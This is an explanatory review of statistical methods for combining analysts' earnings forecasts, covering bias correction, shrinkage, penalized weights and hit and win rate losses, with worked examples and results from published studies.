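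The direction of the error in a company's final forecast was only modestly related to its direction the year before. Of the final forecasts that were too low, 68.4 percent followed one that had also been too low for the same company a year earlier, and of those that were too high, 43.3 percent followed one that had been too high. These figures imply that a forecast had roughly a 67 percent chance of being too low if the previous year's had been too low, and a 56 percent chance if it had been too high, so one year's error is a poor basis for correcting the next forecast.

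An average over more quarters contains more information. Hilary and Hsu found that analysts' average errors on each company accounted for 19 percent of the variation in quarterly forecast errors, while attributes such as the analyst's experience and the company's size accounted for almost none. The 19 percent overstates lasting bias because each average is calculated from the same errors it is meant to explain, so it partly fits them by chance. With eight quarters for each pairing of analyst and company, averages of purely random errors would account for about 12.5 percent. Out-of-sample tests avoid this problem.

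### Correcting each analyst's forecasts

Ban and Mansour ran such a test on quarterly EPS forecasts for S&P 500 and NASDAQ-100 companies. They used I/B/E/S data from 2004 onward and evaluated their method on 10,776 S&P 500 and 2,126 NASDAQ-100 results from 2010 to 2016. They excluded analysts with no earlier forecast for the company.

For each analyst and company, they calculated:

bias = average of (forecast − reported figure) over all earlier quarters

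corrected forecast = new forecast − bias

They then predicted each analyst's relative error after the correction and set the weights with their version of Slavin's scheme, which excludes analysts whose predicted error is above average.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the corrected forecasts. The formula in the paper's appendix uses the uncorrected forecasts, but according to the text, the method adjusts all of them for bias.

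The table applies the method to three analysts covering one company.

| Analyst | Average past error | New forecast | Corrected forecast | Predicted relative error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | −3¢ | $1.00 | $1.03 | −20% | 70% |
| L | −1¢ | $1.03 | $1.04 | −10% | 30% |
| M | +2¢ | $1.04 | $1.02 | +30% | 0% |

The consensus is $1.023. Bias correction alone raises it to $1.030, and the weights raise it further to $1.033.

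Ban and Mansour compared the absolute error of their forecast with that of the equal-weighted average. They report the median percentage improvement and the reduction in total absolute error.

| Version | Median gain: S&P 500 | Median gain: NASDAQ-100 | Total error reduction: S&P 500 | Total error reduction: NASDAQ-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bias correction and weights | 20.9% | 27.7% | 16.7% | 23.9% |
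| Individual bias correction only | 14.7% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Weights only | 2.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| One bias correction per company, and weights | 16.9% | 25.8% | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| One general bias correction, and weights | 14.5% | 19.8% | 11.4% | 17.5% |

By the median, bias correction reduces error about four to six times as much as the weights do. Ban and Mansour conclude from this that analysts differ only modestly in expertise. The result is less clear for total error, since for NASDAQ-100 companies the weights alone reduced it almost as much as bias correction alone.

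Bias correction can also produce a combined forecast above the highest individual forecast or below the lowest, which no average with positive weights can do. About a quarter of the reported figures fell outside that range.

For S&P 500 companies, the weights added 6.2 percentage points to the median gain after the bias correction, compared with 2.6 points without it. We would expect this if large past errors partly reflect a consistent bias, but there was no such difference for NASDAQ-100 companies.

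The weights depended little on predictors other than past error and forecast age. The next table gives the full method's median gain with each predictor left out in turn.

| Predictor left out | S&P 500 | NASDAQ-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 27.7% |
| Past error after bias correction | 17.9% | 26.2% |
| Forecast age | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| Experience with the company | 20.5% | 27.4% |
| Brokerage size | 20.9% | 27.9% |

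The past error in this table is close to Hilary and Hsu's measure of consistency, because it excludes the analyst's average bias.

### How much of the gain comes from individual bias

Ban and Mansour describe individual bias as much larger than analysts' general pessimism, but their results do not show that correcting it contributes more to the gain. For the S&P 500, adding one general correction to the weights raised the median gain from 2.6 to 14.5 percent, and individual corrections raised it to 20.9 percent. The general correction therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, as it did for the NASDAQ-100. Measured by total error, it achieved about half for both indexes.

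A correction for each company captures still more. When the same analysts have forecast the company every quarter and get equal weight, correcting each forecast gives the same result as correcting the consensus by its average past error. In the example above, the three analysts' biases average −0.67 cents, so both methods raise the consensus from $1.023 to $1.030.

Company-wide and individual corrections give different results when the group of analysts changes. If M stops covering the company, the consensus of K and L is $1.015. The old company-wide correction would raise it to only $1.022, although K and L are on average 2 cents too low. Individual corrections raise it to $1.035. Individual corrections also matter when the weights are unequal, because the remaining bias then depends on which analysts get more weight.

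Using records for brokerages instead of analysts reduced the median gain only from 20.9 to 19.8 percent for the S&P 500, and from 27.7 to 27.6 percent for the NASDAQ-100. Ban and Mansour take the decline as evidence that the bias comes from the analyst. But if a brokerage has only one analyst covering a company, the two records are identical until that analyst leaves, so this test can barely distinguish analyst bias from brokerage bias.

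Ban and Mansour also found that at least one analyst was exactly right in more than half of the NASDAQ-100 announcements, and they suggest that the main difficulty is identifying that analyst in advance. However, luck could explain much of this pattern. If each of 20 analysts has an independent 5 percent chance of matching the reported figure, at least one will match it 64 percent of the time.

### Whether the gains would hold up in practice

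Bias correction is especially likely to look better when judged by the median error than by the average error. If seven of ten companies beat the consensus by 3 cents and the other three miss it by 5 cents, the average forecast error is −0.6 cents, and the correction adds 0.6 cents to every forecast.

| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for the seven that beat | 3.0¢ | 2.4¢ | 20% |
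| Error for the three that missed | 5.0¢ | 5.6¢ | −12% |
| Average absolute error | 3.60¢ | 3.36¢ | 7% |
| Mean squared error | 13.80 | 13.44 | 3% |

The median improvement is 20 percent because most companies beat the consensus. But the correction increases the error for every company that misses it, and mean squared error falls by only 3 percent. About 30 percent of the S&P 500 results in Ban and Mansour's sample missed the consensus, so their median gains probably overstate the improvement too.

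Their choice of companies may also have improved their results. They used the indexes' 2016 members for the whole period, a list nobody could have known in 2010. Companies that kept beating forecasts were more likely to join an index or remain in it, and adding a few cents to every forecast works best for such companies. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) found that selecting companies at the end of a period instead of the beginning could inflate stock returns by as much as 8 percent a year.

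The effect on forecast errors was probably smaller, since the beat rate for S&P 500 companies is also high in FactSet's later figures, which do not depend on 2016 index membership. But the beat rate is lower among US companies in general. *Earnings Surprises, Mispricing, and the Dispersion Anomaly* (Veenman and Verwijmeren, 2020) found positive surprises in 63.0 percent of 287,587 company-quarters from 1993 to 2018. A correction that works for large companies might therefore improve forecasts less for other companies.

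Ban and Mansour also excluded results that differed from the consensus by more than 50 cents, treating them as probable data errors. This removed fewer than 5 percent of results, but some of those were probably genuine. Investors cannot exclude such surprises in advance. The average absolute surprise in the remaining sample was about 7 cents, so one 80-cent surprise would have added about as much to the total error as 11 average ones.

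Each bias estimate used only earlier results, but the researchers chose some settings by comparing results from the evaluation period. They chose a weighting exponent of 1.2 over Slavin's 2 because it fit the data better, but this added only 0.7 percentage points to the median gain for each index. The choice of bias correction mattered more, with median gains for the S&P 500 ranging from 14.5 to 20.9 percent. Individual correction was best for both indexes, but many companies belong to both, so the two results are not independent.

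The gain also depends on analysts staying as pessimistic as before. In the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch, combined S&P 500 earnings were only 2.7 percent above forecasts instead of the usual 7.5 percent. If the forecast was 100, adding 7.5 percent would have increased the error from 2.7 to 4.8, so a partial correction would have been safer.

### Estimating bias and weights in one regression

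A regression can estimate the bias correction and the weights at the same time. In its basic form, it relates past results to the analysts' forecasts:

reported EPS = a + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_N F_N + unexplained part

Here a corrects for constant bias and the w's are the weights. Because estimating many weights is unreliable, a simpler version uses only the change in earnings implied by the consensus:

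reported change = a + b × forecast change + unexplained part

Suppose a is 2 cents and b is 0.8. If analysts expect earnings to rise by 10 cents, the regression also predicts a 10-cent rise. If they expect a 30-cent rise, it predicts 26 cents, and if they expect a 10-cent fall, it predicts a fall of only 6 cents. The regression corrects forecasts that exaggerate changes in earnings as well as forecasts that are always too high or too low. Subtracting the average past error would correct only the second problem.

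*Forecasting earnings with combination of analyst forecasts* (Lin, Tao and Wu, 2022) develops a regression-based method for combining analysts' forecasts. The method significantly reduced bias and consistently outperformed the consensus over time and across companies with different characteristics. Adding information about the company and the economy improved the forecasts further.

The gains were largest when analysts disagreed most, when their forecasts were most biased, and when they misreacted most to earnings news. Greater bias and stronger misreactions leave more error that can be predicted and corrected. Disagreement makes the choice of weights matter more, since any weights that add up to one produce the same average when all the forecasts are identical.

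Share prices also responded more strongly to each unit of surprise when Lin and colleagues measured surprises against their combined forecast instead of the consensus. We would expect this if investors already allow for some of the bias and the combined forecast is closer to their actual expectations.

If the regression beats the unadjusted consensus, much of the gain could come from removing a constant bias, so the comparison does not show how much the regression's weights contribute. In Capistrán and Timmermann's survey tests, bias correction alone beat the simple average. For company earnings, the fair benchmark is therefore an average of recent forecasts, corrected for the average error of past forecasts for that company.

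## Shrinkage: how far to trust a short track record

Subtracting an analyst's average past error from the next forecast helps only if that average measures a lasting bias. Over a few quarters it may mostly measure luck. Shrinkage allows for this by moving an estimate part of the way toward a more stable value, and further when there are fewer data. When combining forecasts, we can shrink:

- an analyst's estimated bias or skill, toward the average for the group
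- the combination weights, toward equality
- the pooled forecast, toward a benchmark such as last year's earnings

Each of these deals with a different problem. Equal weighting, for example, does not correct a bias that all the analysts share.

### How much of a measured bias to believe

Suppose analysts' true biases vary around a group average, m, with a standard deviation of τ. An analyst's error in any quarter is their bias plus noise with a standard deviation of σ. If we average the errors over n quarters to get a measured bias, B, the noise in B has a variance of σ²/n. We then move from the group average toward B by a fraction k:

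estimated bias = m + k × (B − m)

This estimate misses a fraction 1 − k of the analyst's true difference from the group and picks up a fraction k of the noise. The two are independent, so:

mean squared error of the estimate = (1 − k)²τ² + k²σ²/n

Raising k reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when (1 − k)τ² = kσ²/n, which gives the shrinkage factor:

k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

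Suppose a group of analysts has an average bias of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 cent for their true biases and 6 cents for the quarterly noise. After 12 quarters, the noise in an analyst's average error has a variance of 36/12, or 3, so k is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If an analyst's forecasts have been 4 cents too low on average, we should add only 1 cent to the next one.

The table shows how this changes with the length of the record. The last three columns give the mean squared error of our estimate of the bias, in squared cents.

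| Quarters observed | Share of measured bias to believe | No correction | Full correction | Shrunken correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 25% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 36 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 108 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With this much noise, subtracting the whole measured bias makes forecasts worse until the record is nine years long. The shrunken correction helps from the start, but after 12 quarters it lowers the expected squared error of the analyst's next forecast by only 0.7 percent, from 37 to 36.75.

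Ban and Mansour's much larger gains are still plausible, because a general correction achieved at least half of them. That correction uses the group average, m, which is estimated from thousands of forecasts and so needs little shrinkage. Their general correction corresponds to a k of 0 and their individual correction to a k of 1, and a shrunken correction would fall between the two.

Comparing analysts with their peers can reduce the noise. If shocks common to all analysts covering the company account for 27 of the 36 squared cents, measuring each error against the peer average leaves about 9 squared cents of noise. After 12 quarters, our estimate of an analyst's true difference from the others would then be 57 percent of the measured difference. The bias that all of them share is harder to estimate, because the common shocks remain in the company's record.

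In practice we have to estimate τ and σ too. We can estimate σ from the quarter-to-quarter variation in each analyst's errors. The measured biases should have a variance of τ² + σ²/n across analysts, so subtracting σ²/n leaves τ². In the example, measured biases with a standard deviation of 2 cents have a variance of 4, and subtracting 3 leaves 1. If the result is zero or negative, we have no evidence that the analysts' biases differ, and everyone should get the group's correction. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

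We can also check k directly. If biases last, k equals the correlation between analysts' average errors in two separate periods of n quarters. The same holds for skill, so the correlation of 0.08 that Chan and colleagues found between accuracy scores in successive years is the shrinkage factor for a one-year record. Changes in bias or skill over time lower this correlation, while the formula assumes there are no such changes.

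### Pooling an analyst's record across companies

An analyst who has covered one company for 12 quarters has often covered others for just as long. If the analyst is cautious by habit, the errors on those companies contain information about the bias on this one. A hierarchical model uses this information by splitting the average error into levels:

average error = general bias + company effect + analyst effect + effect specific to this analyst and company + noise

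Each effect has its own variance, and the model shrinks each estimate according to how much data it rests on.

Suppose the general bias and company effects are zero, and the variance of 1 squared cent in true biases consists half of analyst effects and half of specific ones. For an analyst with 12 quarters on each of ten companies and independent noise, the best estimate is:

bias on this company = 0.65 × average error on all ten + 0.14 × (average error on this company − average error on all ten)

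If the analyst's forecasts have averaged 4 cents too low for this company and 2 cents too low across all ten, we should add 1.6 cents to the next forecast. If the average error across all ten is zero, we should add only 0.6 cents. Using all ten companies reduces the mean squared error of the estimate from 0.75 to 0.58, as much as extending the record on the single company from 12 quarters to 26 would.

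But analysts usually cover companies in the same industry, so a single shock can affect several of their forecasts at once. If the noise has a correlation of just 0.2 between companies, pooling reduces the mean squared error only to 0.70.

A hierarchical model can also handle an analyst with no record. It estimates the analyst's effect as zero and applies the company's usual correction, which then changes gradually as the analyst's errors accumulate. Michaely and colleagues found that accuracy carries over between companies, which supports including an analyst effect for skill but does not show that bias carries over to the same extent.

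### How quickly investors trust a record

Chen, Francis and Jiang, in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, derive the same shrinkage factor for investors judging an analyst's accuracy. They illustrate it with three analysts whom investors initially expect to have an average error of 0.10. The table also includes the weights implied by their later estimate of the speed of learning.

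| Analyst | Number of past errors | Average past error | Weight on the record | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.01 | 98% | 0.012 |
| B | 2 | 0.01 | 17% | 0.085 |
| C | 100 | 0.04 | 91% | 0.045 |

A and B have equally good averages, but investors should trust C more than B because two good forecasts are weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 73,187 quarterly forecasts from 1990 to mid-2000 by analysts new to the Zacks database. They measured how strongly share prices responded over two days to the difference between an analyst's forecast and the consensus. Prices responded more to analysts with accurate records, and the effect grew with the length of the record. When the regression included both past accuracy and past accuracy multiplied by the weight for the record's length, only the weighted term was significant.

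The estimated speed implies that investors give an analyst's record half the weight after about ten errors. This looks too fast. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 for analysts on a single company, which implies that a record deserves half the weight only after 24 annual forecasts. Ten errors may also span just a few quarters, because analysts often forecast the same quarter more than once.

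The two figures measure different things, however. Chen and colleagues divided errors by the share price and did not compare analysts with their peers. A good record in their data may therefore partly show that the company is easy to forecast, which investors can learn quickly. Their main result held when they let the price response differ between companies, but they estimated the speed of learning without this adjustment. Their regression also explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in returns, so their estimate of the speed is probably imprecise.

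### Pulling the weights toward equality

Shrinking estimates of skill also makes the weights more equal. Suppose three analysts have mean squared errors of 9, 25 and 41 over 12 quarters. Weighting each analyst by the inverse of their mean squared error gives weights of 63, 23 and 14 percent. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a mean squared error measured over n quarters has a sampling variance of 2/n times its true value squared. For an analyst with a true value of 25, that is 104. If true values vary between analysts with a standard deviation of 6, we should keep 36/(36 + 104), or about a quarter, of each analyst's measured difference from the average of 25. The estimates become 21, 25 and 29, and the weights become 39, 33 and 28 percent.

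Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, shrank the weights themselves. They started with weights from a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts and moved them toward equality, letting the data determine how far. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, explains that their method uses the same shrinkage factor for every forecaster:

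shrunken weight = a × regression weight + (1 − a) ÷ N

If the regression gives three analysts weights of 1.10, 0.30 and −0.40, and a is 0.25, the shrunken weights are 0.525, 0.325 and 0.15. Using these weights is the same as adding a quarter of the regression's pooled forecast to three-quarters of the consensus. If the regression's forecast is $1.12 and the consensus is $1.04, the result is $1.06.

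Using a single shrinkage factor for all analysts is simple, but it shrinks the weight of an analyst with a long record as much as a newcomer's. Diebold and Pauly found that a large amount of shrinkage was best in their example, which used forecasts of US gross national product.

We can see why by comparing the gain from perfect weights with the cost of estimating them. Let G be the fraction by which equal weights raise the squared error above the best possible. According to Elliott, estimating the weights of N forecasters from T periods should raise it by a fraction of roughly (N − 1)/T, which we can call C. If the estimated weights are right on average, the excess error of the shrunken weights is (1 − a)²G + a²C. This has the same form as the error in an estimated bias, so the best choice is:

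a = G ÷ (G + C)

With five analysts and 20 quarters, C is 4/20, or 20 percent. In the earlier example with a common error of 10 cents, G was about 3 percent. This makes the best value of a 0.13, so the weights should stay close to equal. With that value, the squared error is 2.6 percent above the best possible, which is only slightly better than the 3 percent for the equal-weighted consensus but far better than the 20 percent for the unshrunken estimates.

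Combining forecasts with unshrunken weights can be less accurate than taking a simple average. Using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had predicted US economic growth in at least 15 of the same quarters, and estimated weights from the first two-thirds of each group's record. In the remaining third, the simple average was more accurate than the weighted one for more than half of the groups.

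Equal weights are a natural target for shrinkage when we have no prior reason to favor one forecaster. According to Elliott, Clemen and Winkler (1986) showed that the simple average can be the best combination if we treat forecasters as interchangeable before seeing their records. Equal weights also perform well in practice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equal-weighted combination ranked third for yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition, against far more complex methods.

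### Penalties on unequal weights

Later methods estimate and shrink the weights in one step. Diebold and Shin (2019), whose work *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) summarizes, add a penalty for departing from equality. In the ridge version, the weights minimize:

mean squared error on past data + λ × sum of (wᵢ − 1/N)²

When λ is zero, this gives the ordinary regression weights, and as λ grows the weights approach equality. The LASSO version penalizes the absolute size of each departure from equal weight instead of its square, so it can give some analysts exactly the equal weight. Standard ridge and LASSO penalties pull the weights toward zero, which makes little sense here because giving every analyst zero weight would discard all the forecasts.

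*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) points out that when the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, the standard ridge penalty favors equal weights and the standard LASSO penalty has no effect. For two analysts, the squared weights, which ridge penalizes, add up to 0.50 if the split is 50–50 and 0.68 if it is 80–20. LASSO penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 either way.

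When analysts' errors are uncorrelated, the ridge penalty has the same effect as adding λ to each analyst's error variance, so the weights are proportional to 1/(σᵢ² + λ). The table applies this to the earlier example of three analysts.

| λ | Analyst with 4¢ errors | Analyst with 5¢ errors | Analyst with 8¢ errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 100 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

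The second row matches the weights we got earlier from the inverse of each analyst's total squared error with a common error of 10 cents. The common error acts like a penalty, which helps explain why simple inverse-error weights usually do little harm.

We cannot choose λ by its fit to the data that produced the weights, because zero would always fit best. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) estimates weights on one period, chooses the amount of shrinkage on a second and tests the forecasts on a third. Five years of quarterly earnings is too short a record to divide this way. Choosing one λ for thousands of companies would be more reliable. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) develops penalized weights for related forecasting tasks.

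The target doesn't have to be equality. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, pull the weights toward prior weights, sᵢ, based on each forecaster's record. One version minimizes:

sum of wᵢ² × (forecast − center of all forecasts)² + λ × sum of (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

The prior weights can come from track records of different lengths and periods, so the method can handle forecasters who enter and leave. It outperformed the main alternatives on Walmart product sales and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

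The first term could cause problems with company earnings because it reduces the weight of any forecast far from the others. If only one analyst of five has allowed for a plant closure, that analyst's forecast will be an outlier and also the best of the five. Su and colleagues recognize that outliers may contain private information, and they rely on the forecaster's record to keep such forecasts from losing too much weight. This would help little when an analyst with an average record revises first.

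None of these studies tested its weights on analysts' earnings forecasts. They used economic statistics, retail sales and measures of market risk, for which forecasters often have longer shared records than the analysts who cover one company. We don't know how much penalized weights would improve on an average of recent earnings forecasts. The calculation with five analysts suggests the gain would be small unless some analysts have information that others lack.

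In *And Pythia said*, Arakelian and Tsionas applied shrinkage to stock analysts' buy and sell recommendations rather than their forecasts. Using 925,555 recommendations from 1999 to April 2020, they shrank each analyst's estimated effect on share returns toward zero. They found that very few analysts had a noticeable effect. Their method assumes in advance that most effects are close to zero, which makes this result more likely, but it also predicted returns better out of sample than other shrinkage methods. An analyst's influence on share prices is different from accuracy in forecasting earnings.

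### Shrinking the pooled forecast toward last year's earnings

The earlier regression of reported earnings changes on forecast changes is also a form of shrinkage. Without its constant, it uses only a fraction b of the predicted change, which moves the pooled forecast toward last year's EPS.

If actual changes have a standard deviation of 50 cents and the pooled forecast equals the actual change plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 cents, the shrinkage factor is 2,500/(2,500 + 625), or 0.8. A predicted rise of 30 cents then becomes 24 cents.

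This is right only if analysts have not already made the same adjustment. An analyst who calculates a rise of 30 cents may publish 24 because such calculations tend to overshoot. Shrinking that forecast again would make it less accurate, so we have to estimate b from past forecasts and results instead of calculating it from the size of the errors.

De Silva and Thesmar's results show that b should differ by horizon. The squared error of the shrunken forecast is a parabola in b, so if using the whole predicted change is worse than using none of it, the best b must be below one-half. That was the case two and three years ahead, where the no-change forecast beat the analysts. One year ahead the analysts were more accurate, so the best b was above one-half.

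### Hidden groups of analysts

Nagpal, Tillman and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Consensus*, tested a model that corrects bias, weights analysts and shrinks the pooled forecast at the same time. The researchers, most of them at J.P. Morgan, assumed that analysts belong to a few hidden groups that make similar errors. If X is the actual change in a company's EPS from the previous year, an analyst in group g forecasts a change of:

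forecast change = α_g × X + β_g + noise with standard deviation σ_g

The slope, α, shows whether the group exaggerates changes in earnings. If the slope is 1.5, the group's forecasts rise by 15 cents on average when earnings rise by 10 cents. The offset, β, is a constant bias, and σ measures imprecision. Slopes and offsets can differ between years when earnings rise and years when they fall. The model fixes one group's slope at 1 and its offset at 0, so it always includes a group of unbiased analysts.

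Nagpal and colleagues also worked out when correcting biased analysts' forecasts is better than excluding them. Suppose there are equal numbers of biased and unbiased analysts, and the biased ones have a slope of 0.5 and 1.5 times the noise variance. Dividing their forecasts by 0.5 corrects the slope but doubles the noise, so including them with equal weight is worse than leaving them out. Including them is better if their weight is reduced to allow for the extra noise. With such weights, and a negligible pull toward zero, the corrected forecasts always help if their original noise variance is no more than twice that of the unbiased group. This assumes that we know which group each analyst belongs to and each group's slope and offset.

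In practice, the method has to learn these from past forecasts:

1. Give each analyst a probability of belonging to each group, and give each group a starting slope, offset and noise level.
2. Adjust all of these gradually to maximize a lower bound on the likelihood of the past data, a technique called variational inference. A penalty pulls the slopes toward 1 and the offsets toward 0.
3. Stop when the fit to a separate validation period begins to worsen.
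4. Repeat from ten random starting points and keep the version with the smallest validation error.

To forecast a new result, the method uses Gibbs sampling, which draws the unknown quantities in turn many times. It starts from the consensus, assigns each analyst to a group at random using the learned probabilities, and draws a value for the actual change given those groups. It then checks whether that value is a rise or a fall and repeats. The forecast is the average of the draws. For a given assignment to groups, with Fᵢ as analyst i's forecast change, the expected change is:

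sum of αᵢ(Fᵢ − βᵢ)/σᵢ² ÷ (λ₀ + sum of αᵢ²/σᵢ²)

Here λ₀ pulls the result weakly toward zero, meaning no change from last year.

Suppose two analysts from the unbiased group, with noise of 5 cents, predict rises of 10 and 8 cents. A third predicts a rise of 20 cents and belongs to a group with a slope of 1.5, an offset of 2 cents and noise of 10 cents. The third forecast corresponds to an actual rise of (20 − 2)/1.5, or 12 cents. The consensus rise is 12.7 cents, while the formula without the pull toward zero gives 9.7 cents. A weak pull, with λ₀ equal to 1/40², lowers the formula's estimate to 9.6 cents.

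The model shrinks the groups' slopes and offsets, but not analysts' membership of the groups. For each analyst, the fitting step multiplies each group's fit by the analyst's probability of belonging to that group, then adds up the results. This total is highest when the best-fitting group gets all the probability, even if the analyst has made only two past forecasts. Stopping the fitting early limits this problem, but a prior on membership would more reliably prevent the model from trusting short records too much.

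### The test on 200 companies

Nagpal and colleagues used annual EPS forecasts from I/B/E/S for the 200 companies with the most analysts. The data included 7,999 analysts and an average of 142 per company over the whole period. They fitted the model to data from 2000 to 2011, validated it on data from 2012 and 2013, and tested it on data from January 2014 to January 2019. They forecast the next annual result from analysts' forecasts made at least six months before it, and the following year's result from forecasts made at least 12 months before.

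The table gives the errors in dollars per share. RMSE is the root mean squared error.

| Method | RMSE: next year | RMSE: year after | Average absolute error: next year | Average absolute error: year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.7090 | 1.6227 | 0.4113 | 0.8571 |
| Inverse past squared error | 0.7288 | 1.6187 | 0.4264 | 0.8530 |
| Regression | 0.7266 | 1.7268 | 0.4292 | 0.9328 |
| Bayesian model, one group | 0.7077 | 1.5877 | 0.4085 | 0.8451 |
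| Bayesian model, hidden groups | 0.7065 | 1.5825 | 0.4085 | 0.8459 |

The hidden-group model reduced the RMSE by 0.4 percent for the next year and by 2.5 percent for the year after. Weighting analysts by the inverse of their past squared error made forecasts for the next year 2.8 percent worse. It improved those for the year after by 0.2 percent, which was within the margin of uncertainty.

Nagpal and colleagues tried ridge regression and random forest regression. Both greatly reduced errors in the training data but did worse than the consensus in the test. They had overfitted to patterns that did not last, even though ridge regression includes a penalty meant to prevent this.

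The single-group version uses one slope, one offset and one noise level for all analysts. It achieved about half of the small RMSE gain for the next year and 87 percent of the gain for the year after. Its average absolute error was the same as the hidden-group model's for the next year and slightly lower for the year after. When the researchers averaged results by company, giving each company equal weight, the single-group version also had a slightly lower RMSE for the year after. Most of the improvement therefore came from a correction that requires no information about individual analysts.

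Even the small differences between the methods are less certain than the published margins imply. The 95 percent margin for the next-year RMSE is about ±0.001. But 200 companies over five years produce only about 1,000 annual results, and if the errors were normally distributed, the margin for an RMSE of 0.71 would be about ±0.03. The published margins may have been calculated as if many forecasts of the same result were independent evidence. The differences between methods are more certain than each RMSE, because all the methods were tested on the same companies. Still, a fair test would resample whole companies and years.

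The consensus in this test was also easier to beat than an average of recent forecasts corrected for the company's past bias. The model does not account for forecast age, and the results do not separate the effects of the slope, the offset and the pull toward last year's earnings. A simple regression of actual changes on the consensus change might have produced much of the gain for the year after.

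## What a combined forecast is meant to predict

An investor may use a combined forecast to estimate the figure a company will report, predict whether the company will beat the consensus, or predict how its share price will react. A forecast can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another.

Suppose the consensus for a company's EPS is $1.00, but investors have noticed that the company usually beats it and expect $1.06. The company reports $1.05, which beats the consensus by 5 cents, but its share price falls because investors expected more. The table shows how three forecasts score. In the last column, an investor is assumed to buy if the forecast is above $1.06 and sell if it is below.

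| Forecast | Error | Closer than the consensus? | Right about the beat? | Right about the share price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.07 | +2¢ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $1.12 | +7¢ | No | Yes | No |
| $0.98 | −7¢ | No | No | Yes |

Nobody publishes the $1.06, so an investor who wants to predict the price reaction has to estimate both what the company will earn and what other investors expect.

### Loss functions, hits and wins

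Estimated combination weights are the ones that would have minimized past losses, as measured by a loss function. Most of the methods described so far use squared error, which favors forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error favors forecasting the median.

van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, argue that neither suits investors who care mainly about beats and misses. They cite evidence that even a small miss can cause a disproportionately large fall in the share price. They use two other measures:

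- A forecast scores a hit if it is on the same side of the consensus as the reported figure.
- A forecast scores a win if it is closer to the reported figure than the consensus is.

Every win is also a hit. A forecast above the consensus, for example, wins only when the reported figure is above the midpoint between the two, and therefore above the consensus. A forecast on the correct side of the consensus but more than twice as far from it as the reported figure is a hit but not a win.

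The earlier example of ten companies shows how the measures differ. Seven beat the consensus by 3 cents, three miss it by 5 cents, and we add the same amount to every forecast.

| Added to the consensus | Hit rate | Win rate | Average absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3.60¢ | 13.80 |
| 0.1¢ | 70% | 70% | 3.56¢ | 13.69 |
| 0.6¢ | 70% | 70% | 3.36¢ | 13.44 |
| 3¢ | 70% | 70% | 2.40¢ | 19.20 |
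| 7¢ | 70% | 0% | 6.40¢ | 54.40 |

Adding 3 cents gives the smallest absolute error but raises the squared error by 39 percent. Adding a tenth of a cent barely changes either error, but it beats the consensus just as often. A forecast can therefore beat the consensus often without being much more accurate.

### A test on the revenue of 23 technology companies

van Eijk and Ghosh combined I/B/E/S forecasts of quarterly revenue from 2015 to 2023. They started with the 25 largest technology companies by market value at the time of the research and dropped two that lacked nine years of data. For each company, they estimated weights from 12 quarters, forecast the next quarter, then moved the window forward by one quarter. This produced 24 out-of-sample forecasts per company, or 552 in all.

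They used only each analyst's latest forecast. They gave weights only to analysts who had forecast the target quarter and at least 90 percent of the 12 quarters before it, which allowed at most one missed quarter. The consensus they compared against included all analysts.

The combined forecast has this form:

log of combined forecast = a + w₁ log F₁ + w₂ log F₂ + … + w_N log F_N

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Logarithms make a 2 percent error count equally for small and large revenues. The intercept, a, corrects for bias, and a value of 0.01 raises the combined forecast by about 1 percent.

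To let recent quarters count more, the researchers multiplied the loss from each past quarter by a factor proportional to e^(−λk), where k is how many quarters ago it was. They tried five values of λ from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, each of the 12 quarters has 8.3 percent of the total weight. The latest quarter has 23 percent if λ is 0.25 and 63 percent if λ is 1.

One method minimized the squared error. Another estimated the probability of a beat with a logistic regression, to maximize hits. A third aimed to maximize wins, which is harder because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of wins unchanged and so gives a computer no indication of which way to move. The researchers therefore replaced the abrupt step between a win and a loss with a smooth curve. If R is the combined forecast's error divided by the consensus error, then:

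smoothed loss = ½ + arctan((|R| − 1) ÷ γ) ÷ π

γ controls how steep the curve is. If γ is 0.1, the loss is 0.25 when the combined forecast's error is 10 percent smaller than the consensus error, 0.75 when it is 10 percent larger, and 0.06 when it is half the consensus error.

The fourth method was a Bayesian model that estimated the weights, the intercept and λ together. It filled in missing forecasts by assuming that each analyst's forecasts tend to return to that analyst's own average. It drew many plausible values for each gap so that the results reflected the uncertainty about the missing forecasts. The other methods filled each gap with the average of the other analysts' forecasts for that quarter. That average is probably the better guess because it reflects news about the quarter, but there were so few gaps that the choice should matter little.

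| Method | Hit rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, average over five values of λ | 79.7% | 61.2% |
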